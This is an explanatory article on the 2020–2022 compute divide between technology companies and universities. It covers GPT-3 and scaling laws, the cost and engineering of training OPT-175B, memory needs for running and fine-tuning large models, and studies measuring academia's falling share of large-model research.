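# The compute divide between industry and academia, and the calls for public research resources, 2020–2022

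## Who could build large language models in 2020

The compute divide is the gap in computing power between large technology firms and most other artificial intelligence researchers, though some accounts put a few elite universities on the firms' side. Compute means the computing power needed to train or run a model. The gap became a policy question between 2020 and 2022, when companies began training language models that almost no university could afford to build, and kept most of them on their own computers. Academics asked for publicly funded shared computers, some companies and volunteer groups released large models of their own, and the US government set up a task force to plan a national research infrastructure.

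In September 2019, the Las Vegas Sun carried a report in which computer scientists warned that AI research was becoming a field of "haves and have-nots". Craig Knoblock, who ran a research lab at the University of Southern California, said "the universities cannot compete" with the big companies' resources. OpenAI, which had started in 2015 as a nonprofit lab, was an example of the trend. It had spent millions of dollars renting computer chips to win at a video game, had become a for-profit company, and had just accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, most of it meant for computing. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted the field to reward efficiency as well as accuracy, and researchers to report how much computation each result took, rather than bigger machines for universities. Eight months later, OpenAI published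 GPT-3, a model whose main novelty was its size.

### How a language model works

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a passage. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside the model. Training means running the model on a large amount of text, comparing its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusting the parameters slightly each time to reduce the error. The values of the parameters after training are called the model's weights. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on examples of one particular task. Inference is running a trained model on new input without changing its weights.

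Most of the work in training or running a large language model is multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for 3D graphics, suit this job because they do many such multiplications at once (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). Researchers count the work in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Training takes roughly three times as many FLOP per token as inference (running the trained model), and it processes hundreds of billions of tokens.

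An application programming interface (API) lets people use a model without having a copy of it. They send text to the owner's computers and get text back. Someone who has the model's weights can examine and change the numbers at every layer, and rerun an experiment years later on exactly the same model. An API user can do only what the interface allows, on whichever version the owner is running at the time.

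### GPT-3 and the bet on size

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters. The largest comparable model before it had 17 billion, and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had 1.5 billion. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia, using GPUs in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

GPT-3's design was close to GPT-2's, but its larger size changed how people could use it. Earlier models generally needed fine-tuning for each new task, often with thousands of labeled examples, whereas GPT-3 could often manage with an instruction and a few examples typed before the question. Used this way, it answered 71.2 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly and beat systems fine-tuned for the task. But on Natural Questions, another question set, it scored 29.9 percent, compared with 36.6 percent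 for a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters.

Developers had a quantitative reason to expect that larger models would do better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss followed a power law, meaning that every doubling of size cut it by the same proportion. With enough training text, loss fell as N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so a model twice as large had about 95 percent of the loss. For compute the exponent was smaller still, about −0.050 when developers spent the budget in the best way, and at that rate halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. These are poor returns, but they were dependable ones, and a company could estimate before a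 training run roughly what the money would buy. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of any extra budget should go into a bigger model and rather little into more text. On their figures, ten times the compute called for a model about five times larger and not quite twice the data. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links that advice to the development of models as large as GPT-3. (DeepMind, Google's sister company in London, revised the advice in March 2022, when it found that model size and data should grow in step.)

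GPT-3 was in part a test of this curve. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that the trend held for another hundredfold increase in compute with only slight departures. GPT-3 also beat the best earlier score on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, by 8 percentage points without seeing any examples and by 18 with a few. A recent doubling of model size had brought a gain of only 1.5 percent on that test, which critics had taken as a sign that scale alone was a dead end. Researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argued that the growth in compute could not last because of the expense, the limited number of AI chips and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of processors. This argument did not challenge the benefits of scale, and if anything it implied that the few organizations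 already holding the chips would keep their lead.

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, although it had eventually released GPT-2's in stages after first withholding them for fear of misuse. On 11 June 2020 it put GPT-3 behind an API, in a private test for approved users. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for research. The models were so expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have used the weights. And a company can cut off an API customer who misuses a model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The second reason is an odd argument for withholding the weights, but it describes the position of most universities fairly well.

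Researchers could apply to an academic access program. OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants, admitted "a very limited number" at the start, and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. In September 2020 it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. OpenAI (2020) said the deal left API access unchanged, while Microsoft (2020) announced it would "exclusively license" the model. The waiting list lasted nearly a year and a half, until OpenAI (2021) opened the API to developers in supported countries on 18 November 2021. Until then, outside researchers needed the company's approval to use GPT-3.

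### From two graphics cards to company clusters

Eight years earlier, a graduate student had trained the most influential model in the field at his parents' house. Alex Krizhevsky used two gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It had 60 million parameters, and a training run took five to six days. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and its success led much of the field to take up neural networks. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* lists the University of Toronto as the affiliation of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. Krizhevsky and colleagues published their GPU code and wrote that their results would improve if one simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. This was a fair forecast of the following decade, though researchers did more than wait.

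*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) put the cost of AlexNet at a few thousand dollars and cited an estimate of several million for GPT-3, around a thousand times as much. The gap in compute was larger. CSET estimated that one of the largest models of 2020 used about 600,000 times as much as AlexNet. The comparison is a little rough because AlexNet was not a generative model; Ganguli and colleagues chose it because it was among the most compute-hungry models of its day. The hardware cost also leaves out the labor of Krizhevsky, who spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. He was unusually skilled with GPUs, so expertise was scarce in 2012 too, but one student could have all the expertise the job required. A model of GPT-3's size required people who could run a large cluster, split one model across many processors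 and keep the system working throughout a long training run.

The change came late and quickly. As recently as 2019, according to the Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI's Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020), two people fresh from their master's degrees had recreated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding it. Nobody outside a company did the same for GPT-3 in the year after it appeared. Other companies did. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, compiled the public announcements of language models with between 100 and 530 billion parameters, and by the end of 2021 their list looked like this:

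| Developer | Country | Model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | USA | GPT-3 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Jurassic-1-Jumbo |
| Baidu | China | Ernie 3.0 Titan |
| DeepMind | UK and USA | Gopher |
| Google | USA | FLAN and LaMDA |
| Huawei | China | Pan Gu |
| Inspur | China | Yuan 1.0 |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA | USA | Megatron-Turing NLG |
| Naver | South Korea | HyperClova |

Every developer on the list is a company. The list covers only publicly announced "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Ganguli and colleagues left out sparse models, which use only some of their parameters at a time and are therefore hard to compare by parameter count, as well as models for computer code or images. The largest freely downloadable language models at the time had 6, 11 and 20 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, built two of them, and BigScience, an international research collaboration,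 built the third.

Model size mattered to researchers partly because some abilities were nearly absent in small models and obvious in large ones. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, which versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got right less than 1 percent of the time, the 13-billion-parameter version 8 percent, and the full model 80 percent. A researcher studying how language models do arithmetic, or how they acquire a more harmful skill, could not learn much from a model that lacked the skill.

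### Building a model and looking inside one

In August 2021, more than a hundred people, most of them at Stanford, gave these systems a collective name. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defined a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. GPT-3 is an example, as is BERT, a much smaller language model that Google released in 2018. The word "foundation" also implies a risk, since hundreds of products built on the same model would all inherit its faults.

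Bommasani and colleagues wrote that companies had built nearly all such models, and that academia had suffered a "loss in accessibility". That phrase covers two complaints, which people at the time often treated as one.

Academics could not train large language models, even those whose weights were public. Anyone could download BERT, and many researchers studied it, but Bommasani and colleagues thought that training foundation models was beyond "the vast majority of AI researchers" because of the computation and engineering involved. They accepted that researchers could often study a small model in place of a large one, because many differences between the two are predictable from scaling laws. The main exception they gave was abilities that appear only at scale. They also thought that examining a finished model might reveal a bias without showing how to train a model free of it.

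The other complaint was that academics could not inspect the models that companies had built. More computers would not have solved this, because a university with a cluster as large as OpenAI's could have trained a model resembling GPT-3 but still would not have had the one people were building products on. Publishing the weights would not have let anyone train a successor, either. Governments could pay for more computing, but access to existing models depended mostly on what companies were willing to share.

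Before training GPT-3, Brown and colleagues tried to remove from the training text any passages that overlapped with the tests they planned to use, since a model trained on the answers would score too well. A bug left some overlaps in place, and by the time they knew, training the model again was too expensive, even for OpenAI. They estimated the effect themselves, judged it minimal on most of the tests, and flagged or withheld the results that looked doubtful. Outsiders with API access could not check the training text for overlaps and had to take the estimate largely on trust.

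### Timeline, September 2019 to January 2023

- **September 2019:** Computer scientists warn in the press that universities cannot match the computing power of large technology companies.
- **January 2020:** Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws.
- **March 2020:** Two Stanford professors, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, call for a US national research cloud.
- **May 2020:** OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper.
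- **June 2020:** OpenAI opens its API to selected users.
- **September 2020:** Microsoft licenses GPT-3.
- **January 2021:** A US law orders the creation of a task force on a National AI Research Resource.
- **June 2021:** The White House launches the task force. In the same week EleutherAI releases GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters.
- **August 2021:** Bommasani and colleagues introduce the term "foundation model".
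- **November 2021:** OpenAI drops the waiting list for its API.
- **May 2022:** Meta offers researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size.
- **July 2022:** BigScience releases BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, which it trained on a French public supercomputer.
- **January 2023:** The task force publishes its final report.

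## What it took to train and inspect a model the size of GPT-3

The main hardware obstacle to training a large model was the enormous amount of arithmetic. Inspecting a finished model meant running it, which took far less arithmetic but a great deal of memory. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens are enough to estimate both requirements.

### The arithmetic of a training run

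For each token it reads, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which is 2 FLOP. In training, the computer then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about 4 more. So:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
= 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9)
= 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, the CSET study behind the comparison with AlexNet, give nearly the same amount as 3,640 petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10^15 operations per second. They estimated that a laptop would need several thousand years to train GPT-3, the world's hundredth-fastest supercomputer two and a half years, and the fastest a little over a week. (Supercomputer rankings use more precise arithmetic than language models need, so a machine full of GPUs would do better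 than its rank implies.)

The best-documented training run of this size is OPT-175B, which Meta built to match GPT-3. Along with the weights, the company published a 114-page logbook of the training. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta used 992 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, each reaching up to 147 teraFLOP per second (TFLOP/s, trillions of operations a second), a little under half of the chip's theoretical peak. At that rate, the GPUs together did about 1.46 × 10^17 FLOP per second and would need 2.16 million seconds, or 25 days of uninterrupted running, to do 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

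The estimate of 25 days is too short because it leaves out repeated work that engineers count in their speeds. The backward step needs intermediate results from the forward step, but storing them all takes too much memory, so large runs discard most of them and compute them again. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) includes this work in its speeds, which raises the total from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8. Meta seems to have counted the same way. Its closing note on the run, cited in Glenn Lockwood's *OPT 175B*, gives a total of 4.30 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 4.2 × 10^23 that 8 FLOP gives for 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. On that count the run needs 33 days. Narayanan and colleagues got 34 days for GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s, and a later Meta paper, *LLaMA* (2023), also assumed 34 days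 for OPT-175B.

The table applies both counts to Meta's cluster and to a laboratory with one eight-GPU server, using 147 TFLOP/s per GPU and 300 billion tokens throughout.

| Model | GPUs | Time at 6 FLOP | Time at 8 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion parameters | 992 A100s | 25 days | 33 days |
| 175 billion parameters | 8 A100s | 8.5 years | 11 years |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 8 A100s | 23 days | 31 days |

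Eleven years is about the length of two PhDs, and the eight cards could not have held the model during training anyway. A model of 1.3 billion parameters was within the laboratory's reach, though real runs of that size are slower than the table suggests. The 1.4-billion-parameter model in EleutherAI's *Pythia* (2023), a family of models built for research, took 7,120 A100-hours, or 37 days on eight cards. The Pythia team trained eight sizes, up to 12 billion parameters, in two versions each, and then had to train the whole set again. The full study used 544,280 A100-hours, nearly eight years on the same server. A well-equipped group could have trained one small model, but it would have struggled to repeat the run many times under controlled conditions, as good experiments often require.

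### Keeping a thousand GPUs working

Meta's training run took about two months, although the computation would have taken only 33 days at 147 TFLOP/s, the top speed the GPUs reached. Lockwood dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days, while Susan Zhang, who led the project, put it at 56. From these figures, Lockwood calculated that the cluster was doing useful work between 52 and 59 percent of the time. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the GPUs probably did not hold their top speed throughout.

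Some of the difficulty comes before training starts, because a model of this size does not fit on one GPU and engineers have to decide how to divide it. Narayanan and colleagues combined three methods:

- **Data parallelism:** Several copies of the model read different text and regularly pool their adjustments.
- **Tensor parallelism:** Several GPUs share the multiplications within a single layer. They exchange results constantly, so this works well only inside one server, where the connections are fastest. It was enough on its own for models of up to about 20 billion parameters.
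- **Pipeline parallelism:** Different servers hold different layers and pass their results along, as on an assembly line. The later servers wait for work at the start of each batch and the earlier ones have nothing to do at the end.

In the simplest pipeline, with *p* stages and a batch cut into *m* pieces, the idle time is (*p* − 1)/*m* of the useful computing time. With 8 stages and 56 pieces, that is one-eighth. Smaller pieces reduce the idle time, but very small ones leave each GPU underused. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed of training, and that merging small GPU operations made a GPT-3-sized model train 19 percent faster. On a cluster of a thousand GPUs, differences of this size are worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. NVIDIA published the code, and Meta combined part of it with its own method,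 which avoids pipelines.

Hardware failures repeatedly interrupted training. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 machines cycled out of the cluster, and they estimated another 70 or more automatic restarts. Together, the restarts averaged well over one a day. One faulty machine can stop the whole run because all the GPUs have to finish each step before any can begin the next. For a manual restart, the engineers paused training, ran tests to find the bad machine, removed it, and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. According to a logbook entry quoted on Hacker News, the cloud provider also accidentally "deleted our entire cluster". BigScience, which trained an equally large model on a smaller cluster, reported only one or two GPU failures a week in *BLOOM* (2022).

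Training also became unstable at several points, when the loss began to climb instead of falling. Meta's engineers usually responded by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. OPT-175B stored its weights as 16-bit numbers, which cannot represent very small values, so the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor to keep small adjustments from rounding to zero. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to collapse and the signals in the model's last layer grew sharply. They therefore looked for restart points where the factor had not yet collapsed and after which the signals would settle. They also lowered a limit on the size of the adjustments, switched to a simpler training algorithm and back when progress stalled, and installed a newer version of NVIDIA's code partway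 through the run.

The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, which use the logbook as a case study, explain that settings that worked for small models did not necessarily work for large ones, and that the team had no time to search extensively for settings at full scale. The team mostly followed settings that other developers had published. A bug in the code for splitting the model had already ruined some early runs, and the team abandoned one full-scale attempt before starting the one that succeeded.

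Ganguli and colleagues write that such a run requires skills including distributed systems engineering, the use of cluster management software such as Kubernetes, low-level GPU programming and continuous testing of code. Someone also had to read the loss curves and decide, while the cluster was running, whether an hour of poor loss values was noise or the start of a divergence. The OPT paper credits ten people with training and monitoring the model, and thanks nine others for resolving infrastructure problems.

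A PhD group seldom had such people. Students generally earn their degrees for research findings, and keeping a cluster running overnight produces few of those. They also had little chance to learn the work, since many of these faults appear only on clusters they could not use. Those who did learn could move to industry, and Ganguli and colleagues warned that universities and governments would need money to hire and keep them. Internships were one way the knowledge moved. Deepak Narayanan's paper lists him under Stanford and Microsoft Research, but he did the work as an intern at NVIDIA, on NVIDIA's supercomputer. Lohn and Musser concluded that a national AI research resource should teach researchers to manage modern AI infrastructure as well as provide computing power. From 2021–2022 onward, the logbook and the published code made the work easier to learn, though a group still needed a large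 cluster to practice on.

### What GPT-3 cost

OpenAI did not publish the cost of training GPT-3. The most widely repeated estimate, $4.6 million, comes from *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020), by Chuan Li, on the website of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Li calculated that the run would take a single GPU 355 years, and priced that time at the lowest cloud rate then available. These figures imply about $1.50 per GPU-hour and a speed of 28 TFLOP/s. Narayanan and colleagues, who assumed more efficient use of the chip, estimated 288 years on one V100, the generation before the A100.

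Lohn and Musser estimated a cost of $1.65 million using Google's chips, but they assumed that the chips ran continuously at their advertised maximum, which no real training run achieves. They deliberately chose a low figure because they were arguing that costs would soon become unsustainable, and they added that $4.6 million was "probably more accurate". They cited Li for the higher figure, so the two publications are not independent evidence for it.

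An hourly cost in Meta's logbook also makes a few million dollars for GPT-3's final run look reasonable, although it concerns a different model on newer chips. The logbook contains a warning that letting machines sit idle "costs $2500/hour". If that was the price of the whole cluster of about 1,000 GPUs, as seems likely, each GPU cost roughly $2.50 an hour and the 63 days came to about $3.8 million. The team had the GPUs for three months, which would have cost about $5.4 million.

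The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. When Zhang and colleagues estimated OPT-175B's carbon emissions, they found that trial runs, smaller comparison models and downtime roughly doubled the total. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) states that experiments during development in some cases use ten times the resources of the final run. None of the estimates for GPT-3 includes salaries. A university with $4.6 million to spend on a copy of GPT-3 would probably have run out of money before finishing it.

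### Running and changing a finished model

Running the model takes far less computation than training it. Reading or writing one token takes about 2 × 175 billion = 350 billion FLOP, which an A100 working at Meta's training speed could do in less than three thousandths of a second. The difficulty is fitting the weights in memory. At two bytes each, 175 billion weights fill 350 GB, and the largest A100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least five of them. In practice it needs somewhat more, because the GPUs also have to store the text they are processing and their intermediate results. A server with eight 80 GB cards has 640 GB and can hold the model comfortably, but the same server with the older 40 GB cards has 320 GB, slightly less than the weights alone require.

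Meta AI announced that its code could "train and deploy the model using only 16 NVIDIA V100 GPUs". This is plausible for deployment. The V100 came with 16 or 32 GB of memory, and sixteen of the larger cards have 512 GB, enough for the weights, while sixteen of the smaller ones have 256 GB, which is too little. Training the model from scratch on sixteen V100s would take 18 years, based on Narayanan and colleagues' figure of 288 years for one card. Meta probably meant that the same code had trained the model on its own cluster and could run it on sixteen cards.

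Fine-tuning needs much more memory than running the model. The usual method keeps about 16 bytes for every parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the training algorithm, called Adam, uses to set the size of each step

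Fine-tuning all 175 billion parameters takes 2.8 TB of GPU memory, or 35 of the 80 GB cards, before counting any intermediate results. The arithmetic is modest by comparison. Eight A100s could fine-tune the model on 10 million tokens in only a few hours if it fitted on them. To reduce the memory needed, a researcher could freeze the original weights and train a small number of added ones, which avoided most of the extra memory but still left 350 GB to store. Researchers could also keep the weights in ordinary computer memory and move them to the GPU a few layers at a time, but this was much slower.

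Looking inside a model means recording or altering the numbers that pass between its layers. OPT-175B has 96 layers, and each produces 12,288 numbers per token. Saving them all at two bytes each takes about 2.4 MB per token, or nearly 5 GB for a passage of 2,048 tokens, the longest the model saw in training. A study of a thousand passages would take about 5 TB. Storage was inconvenient but manageable, because researchers could save only the layers they needed. It was harder to keep the whole model loaded, on machines they controlled, while they tried one idea after another.

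Many groups did not have such machines. Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI said he would love to use OPT-175B but that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure to run this model", according to the newsletter article *GPT-Free*. Some researchers outside Meta did manage to run it within months. In October 2022, they ran it themselves for *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022), a study of whether language models grasp what a speaker implies without saying it. Its six tests took between 26 minutes and five and a half hours each. All the study's experiments on A100s, including those with smaller models, used at most 926 GPU-hours. At the price Lohn and Musser quote for an A100 on Google's cloud, $2.94 an hour, this would cost about $2,700, which many research grants could cover. The study tested only the model's answers, and work on its internals would often take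 longer. Even so, inspecting such a model was far more affordable than training one, which cost several million dollars. For groups with a modest budget for rented GPUs, the main obstacle before May 2022 was that no company would give them the weights of such a model.

### How the requirements had changed by 2026

By the time a university could afford to copy GPT-3, companies would have moved on to larger training runs. ByteDance's *MegaScale* (2024) reported a speed at which 12,288 GPUs would train a 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens in 1.75 days. That is about a third fewer GPU-days than OPT-175B needed, so most of the speedup came from using twelve times as many GPUs. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated that the computing cost of final training runs had grown about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022, though it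 cautioned that individual estimates could be several times too high or too low.

The engineering remained laborious outside the large companies. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes models trained at a public supercomputing center in Barcelona. Training took 36 days for a model with 2 billion parameters and 49 days for one with 7 billion, and was estimated to take 215 days for one with 40 billion. These models were trained on far more text than GPT-3, so the times are not directly comparable with GPT-3's. Hardware faults were still the most common interruption, and the team had to submit a new job by hand after each one.

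Running a large model became much easier, mainly because researchers learned to store each weight in fewer bits. At 8 bits per weight, a 175-billion-parameter model takes 175 GB and fits on three 80 GB cards. At 4 bits it takes 88 GB and needs two cards, and at 3 bits it takes 66 GB and fits on one, although heavy compression loses some accuracy. A researcher can rent one or two such cards by the hour. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) also describes running a 70-billion-parameter model on sixteen second-hand V100s at $60 apiece, the same number and type of card that Meta had named for OPT-175B. The old cards caused more than ten times the carbon emissions per token of NVIDIA's recent B200s. Many researchers no longer needed a model as large as GPT-3, since Meta's LLaMA family of 2023 included capable models that ran on a single GPU.

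Even the memory needed for training has become less of a barrier. Gwern Branwen's *'AI hardware' directory* lists a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues, *MegaTrain*, on training models with more than 100 billion parameters at full precision on one GPU. This method could let a small laboratory fine-tune such models, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic of a full training run. A single A100 would still need about 90 years to repeat GPT-3's.

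## How far universities had fallen behind

By the early 2020s universities had almost stopped building the largest machine-learning models, although they still wrote most research papers. Estimates of the gap therefore depend on whether researchers counted models, papers or hardware, or asked colleagues what limited their work.

### Who built the largest models

Academia's decline is clearest among the largest models of each period. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) took about 650 notable models with estimates of their training compute and selected the quarter that had used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories made about 65 percent of these models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Teams from industry alone made about 81 percent in 2022.

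The imbalance was greatest among models that learn from unlabeled text, images or other data, as GPT-3 does. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022. Companies alone made 16, universities alone made one, and joint teams and other organizations made the remaining six. The largest such model from an academically led team, a 2020 model of protein sequences, used less than 1 percent of the compute used by industry's largest.

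The dataset includes only models that someone judged notable, for example for their many citations, historical importance, record score on some test, or wide use. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped the models that qualified only through use, because companies have customers and universities mostly don't. The remaining criteria still favor companies somewhat, since large models set more records and famous laboratories attract more citations. But the same criteria applied at both ends of the decade, and they would have to favor companies very heavily to produce a fall in universities' share from 65 percent to 10 percent. That share could have fallen even if universities built as many large models as before, because companies could have built more.

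Ganguli and colleagues had plotted a similar decline in 2022. They combined OpenAI's estimates of training compute with later ones, labeled each result as academic or industrial mainly by its first author's employer, and drew a smoothed curve through the academic share. The curve fell steadily while the compute used in the largest experiments grew more than 300,000-fold. They counted first authors affiliated with both a university and a company as industry, reasoning that such people usually preferred the company's computers. This choice lowers the academic share, while the lack of data on models that companies used privately, for search or self-driving cars, raises it. Ganguli and colleagues warned that the data were incomplete, and the curve is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

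MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They put industry's share of the ten largest models at 11 percent in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. These figures don't independently confirm the findings of Besiroglu and colleagues, because both studies took their models from the same dataset and Thompson worked on both. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020.

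### What hardware the papers used

Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware used for papers at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. About 30 percent of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, though some had ordinary hardware.

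"Powerful" here means peak theoretical speed, which leaves out how long each team ran its chips. A doctoral student with one co-author at Google also counts as part of an industry team, so the comparison partly measures who had access to computing power through a co-author. The sample size is also unclear, because a figure caption gives 2,333 papers, whereas the methods section describes a random sample of 519, and the team could work out the training compute for only 109.

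According to the Science article, industry's image classification models in 2021 had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. Parameters are only a rough measure of compute, and a university group might choose a small model because its research doesn't need a big one. Figures from Canada's national research computing platform are better evidence of a shortage. Academic demand for its GPUs had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20 percent of it. Applicants for free computing time have some reason to ask for more than they need, but they would have to ask for five times as much as they need for there to be no shortage.

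### Which universities lost ground

None of these figures separates rich universities from poor ones. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) tried to do so using 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were in AI and 47 in other fields, such as software engineering and mobile computing. They sorted the papers by the authors' employers. The main groups were 46 large technology firms from the Fortune Global 500 list and bands of universities in the QS World University Rankings.

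They wanted to know how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences if deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had not taken off after AlexNet's victory in 2012. A simple comparison of AI conferences with the others would work only if the two sets had been following parallel trends beforehand, which Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm. They used a technique called generalized synthetic control, which constructs an artificial comparison for each AI conference. It works like this:

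1. From the 47 other conferences, the method estimates trends that run through computer science as a whole. The researchers don't have to name these trends or measure them directly.
2. From each AI conference's record before 2012, it estimates how strongly that conference followed each trend.
3. It projects the conference forward from 2012 to 2019 as if those relationships had continued. This projection is the counterfactual.
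4. It subtracts the projection from the actual number of papers and averages the differences over the ten AI conferences and eight years.

In symbols, the number of papers *Y* from one group at conference *i* in year *t* is:

*Y*ᵢₜ = *θ*ᵢₜ*D*ᵢₜ + *βx*ᵢₜ + *λ*ᵢ*f*ₜ + *α*ᵢ + *η*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *D* is 1 for an AI conference from 2012 onward and 0 otherwise, and *θ* is the effect of deep learning. The conference's size is *x*, and *β* is the effect of size on the count. The hidden trends are *f*, and *λ* is the conference's sensitivity to them. The remaining terms are the conference's usual level (*α*), changes common to every conference in a given year (*η*) and random error (*ε*).

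The table gives the estimated effects in papers per conference per year. In the main count, a paper by Google and Stanford counts once for technology firms and once for top-50 universities. The divided count splits each paper among its authors and their affiliations.

| Group | Main count | Divided count |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
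| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The technology firms' gain was small until 2014 but reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Large firms outside technology had no measurable gain. When Ahmed and Wahed excluded the ten largest technology companies, the gain for all firms together fell from 47 papers to 20.

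Companies achieved most of this growth by working with universities, adding about 41 joint papers per conference and only 8 of their own. Their partners were mostly elite. Joint papers with top-50 universities rose by 26, compared with 4 for universities ranked 301–500. Because so many papers were joint, dividing each one among its authors halves the gains at the top of the table and turns those in the middle into losses, leaving every band of universities below the top 50 with a loss.

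A loss in this table means fewer papers than projected. AI conferences grew so much in these years that a university could have published more than it did in 2011 and still show a loss. Ahmed and Wahed put the loss for universities ranked 301–500 at about 25 percent, but they calculated this against an average over all 57 conferences and all 20 years. The percentage at AI conferences alone could be quite different. They also give the loss for ranks 201–300 as 8 papers in one passage, but as 14 in their table and introduction.

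The general pattern held up well when Ahmed and Wahed tested it. They found no effect when they treated software engineering conferences as if deep learning had transformed them, or when they moved the date of the change to 2009. Using university rankings from 2011, which deep learning could not yet have influenced, gave results similar to the main ones. With the US News ranking, the top 50's gain fell to 19 papers, so its size depends a good deal on which universities count as elite. Ahmed and Wahed also acknowledge that companies may have moved researchers into AI from other fields, which would lower company numbers at the comparison conferences and exaggerate the gain in AI.

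Some institutions had never published much AI research. The 55 historically Black colleges and universities on Ahmed and Wahed's list had published 260 papers at the AI conferences in twenty years, 157 of them from South Carolina State University, compared with 3,302 from Microsoft. The rise of deep learning had no measurable effect on how many papers these colleges and universities published.

### Was compute the cause?

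Ahmed and Wahed attributed the divergence partly to unequal access to computing power, which they called the "compute divide". Their main method cannot establish this, because it estimates how AI conferences changed after 2012, whatever the cause, and compute was not the only thing that changed. Companies had also begun to bid for AI researchers and to use large private collections of data. The Science article reports that 21 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry in 2004 and almost 70 percent in 2020. A department that had lost its deep-learning specialists would have published less even with plenty of GPUs. The study also has no data on the computers of any individual university, and university rankings are no substitute for that data.

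Ahmed and Wahed tried to test the effect of compute more directly by comparing the number of papers with OpenAI's yearly estimates of the compute used for the best-known models. After 2012, an increase of one standard deviation in estimated compute was associated with 29 more papers per conference from firms and 4 more from top-50 universities, but fewer from universities ranked below 100. However, the measure has only one value for each year, the same for Google as for a small college, so anything else that grew in AI after 2012 would have produced a similar correlation. Estimated compute also grew so fast that 2019 accounts for about 85 percent of the twenty-year total, so the result depends heavily on that year.

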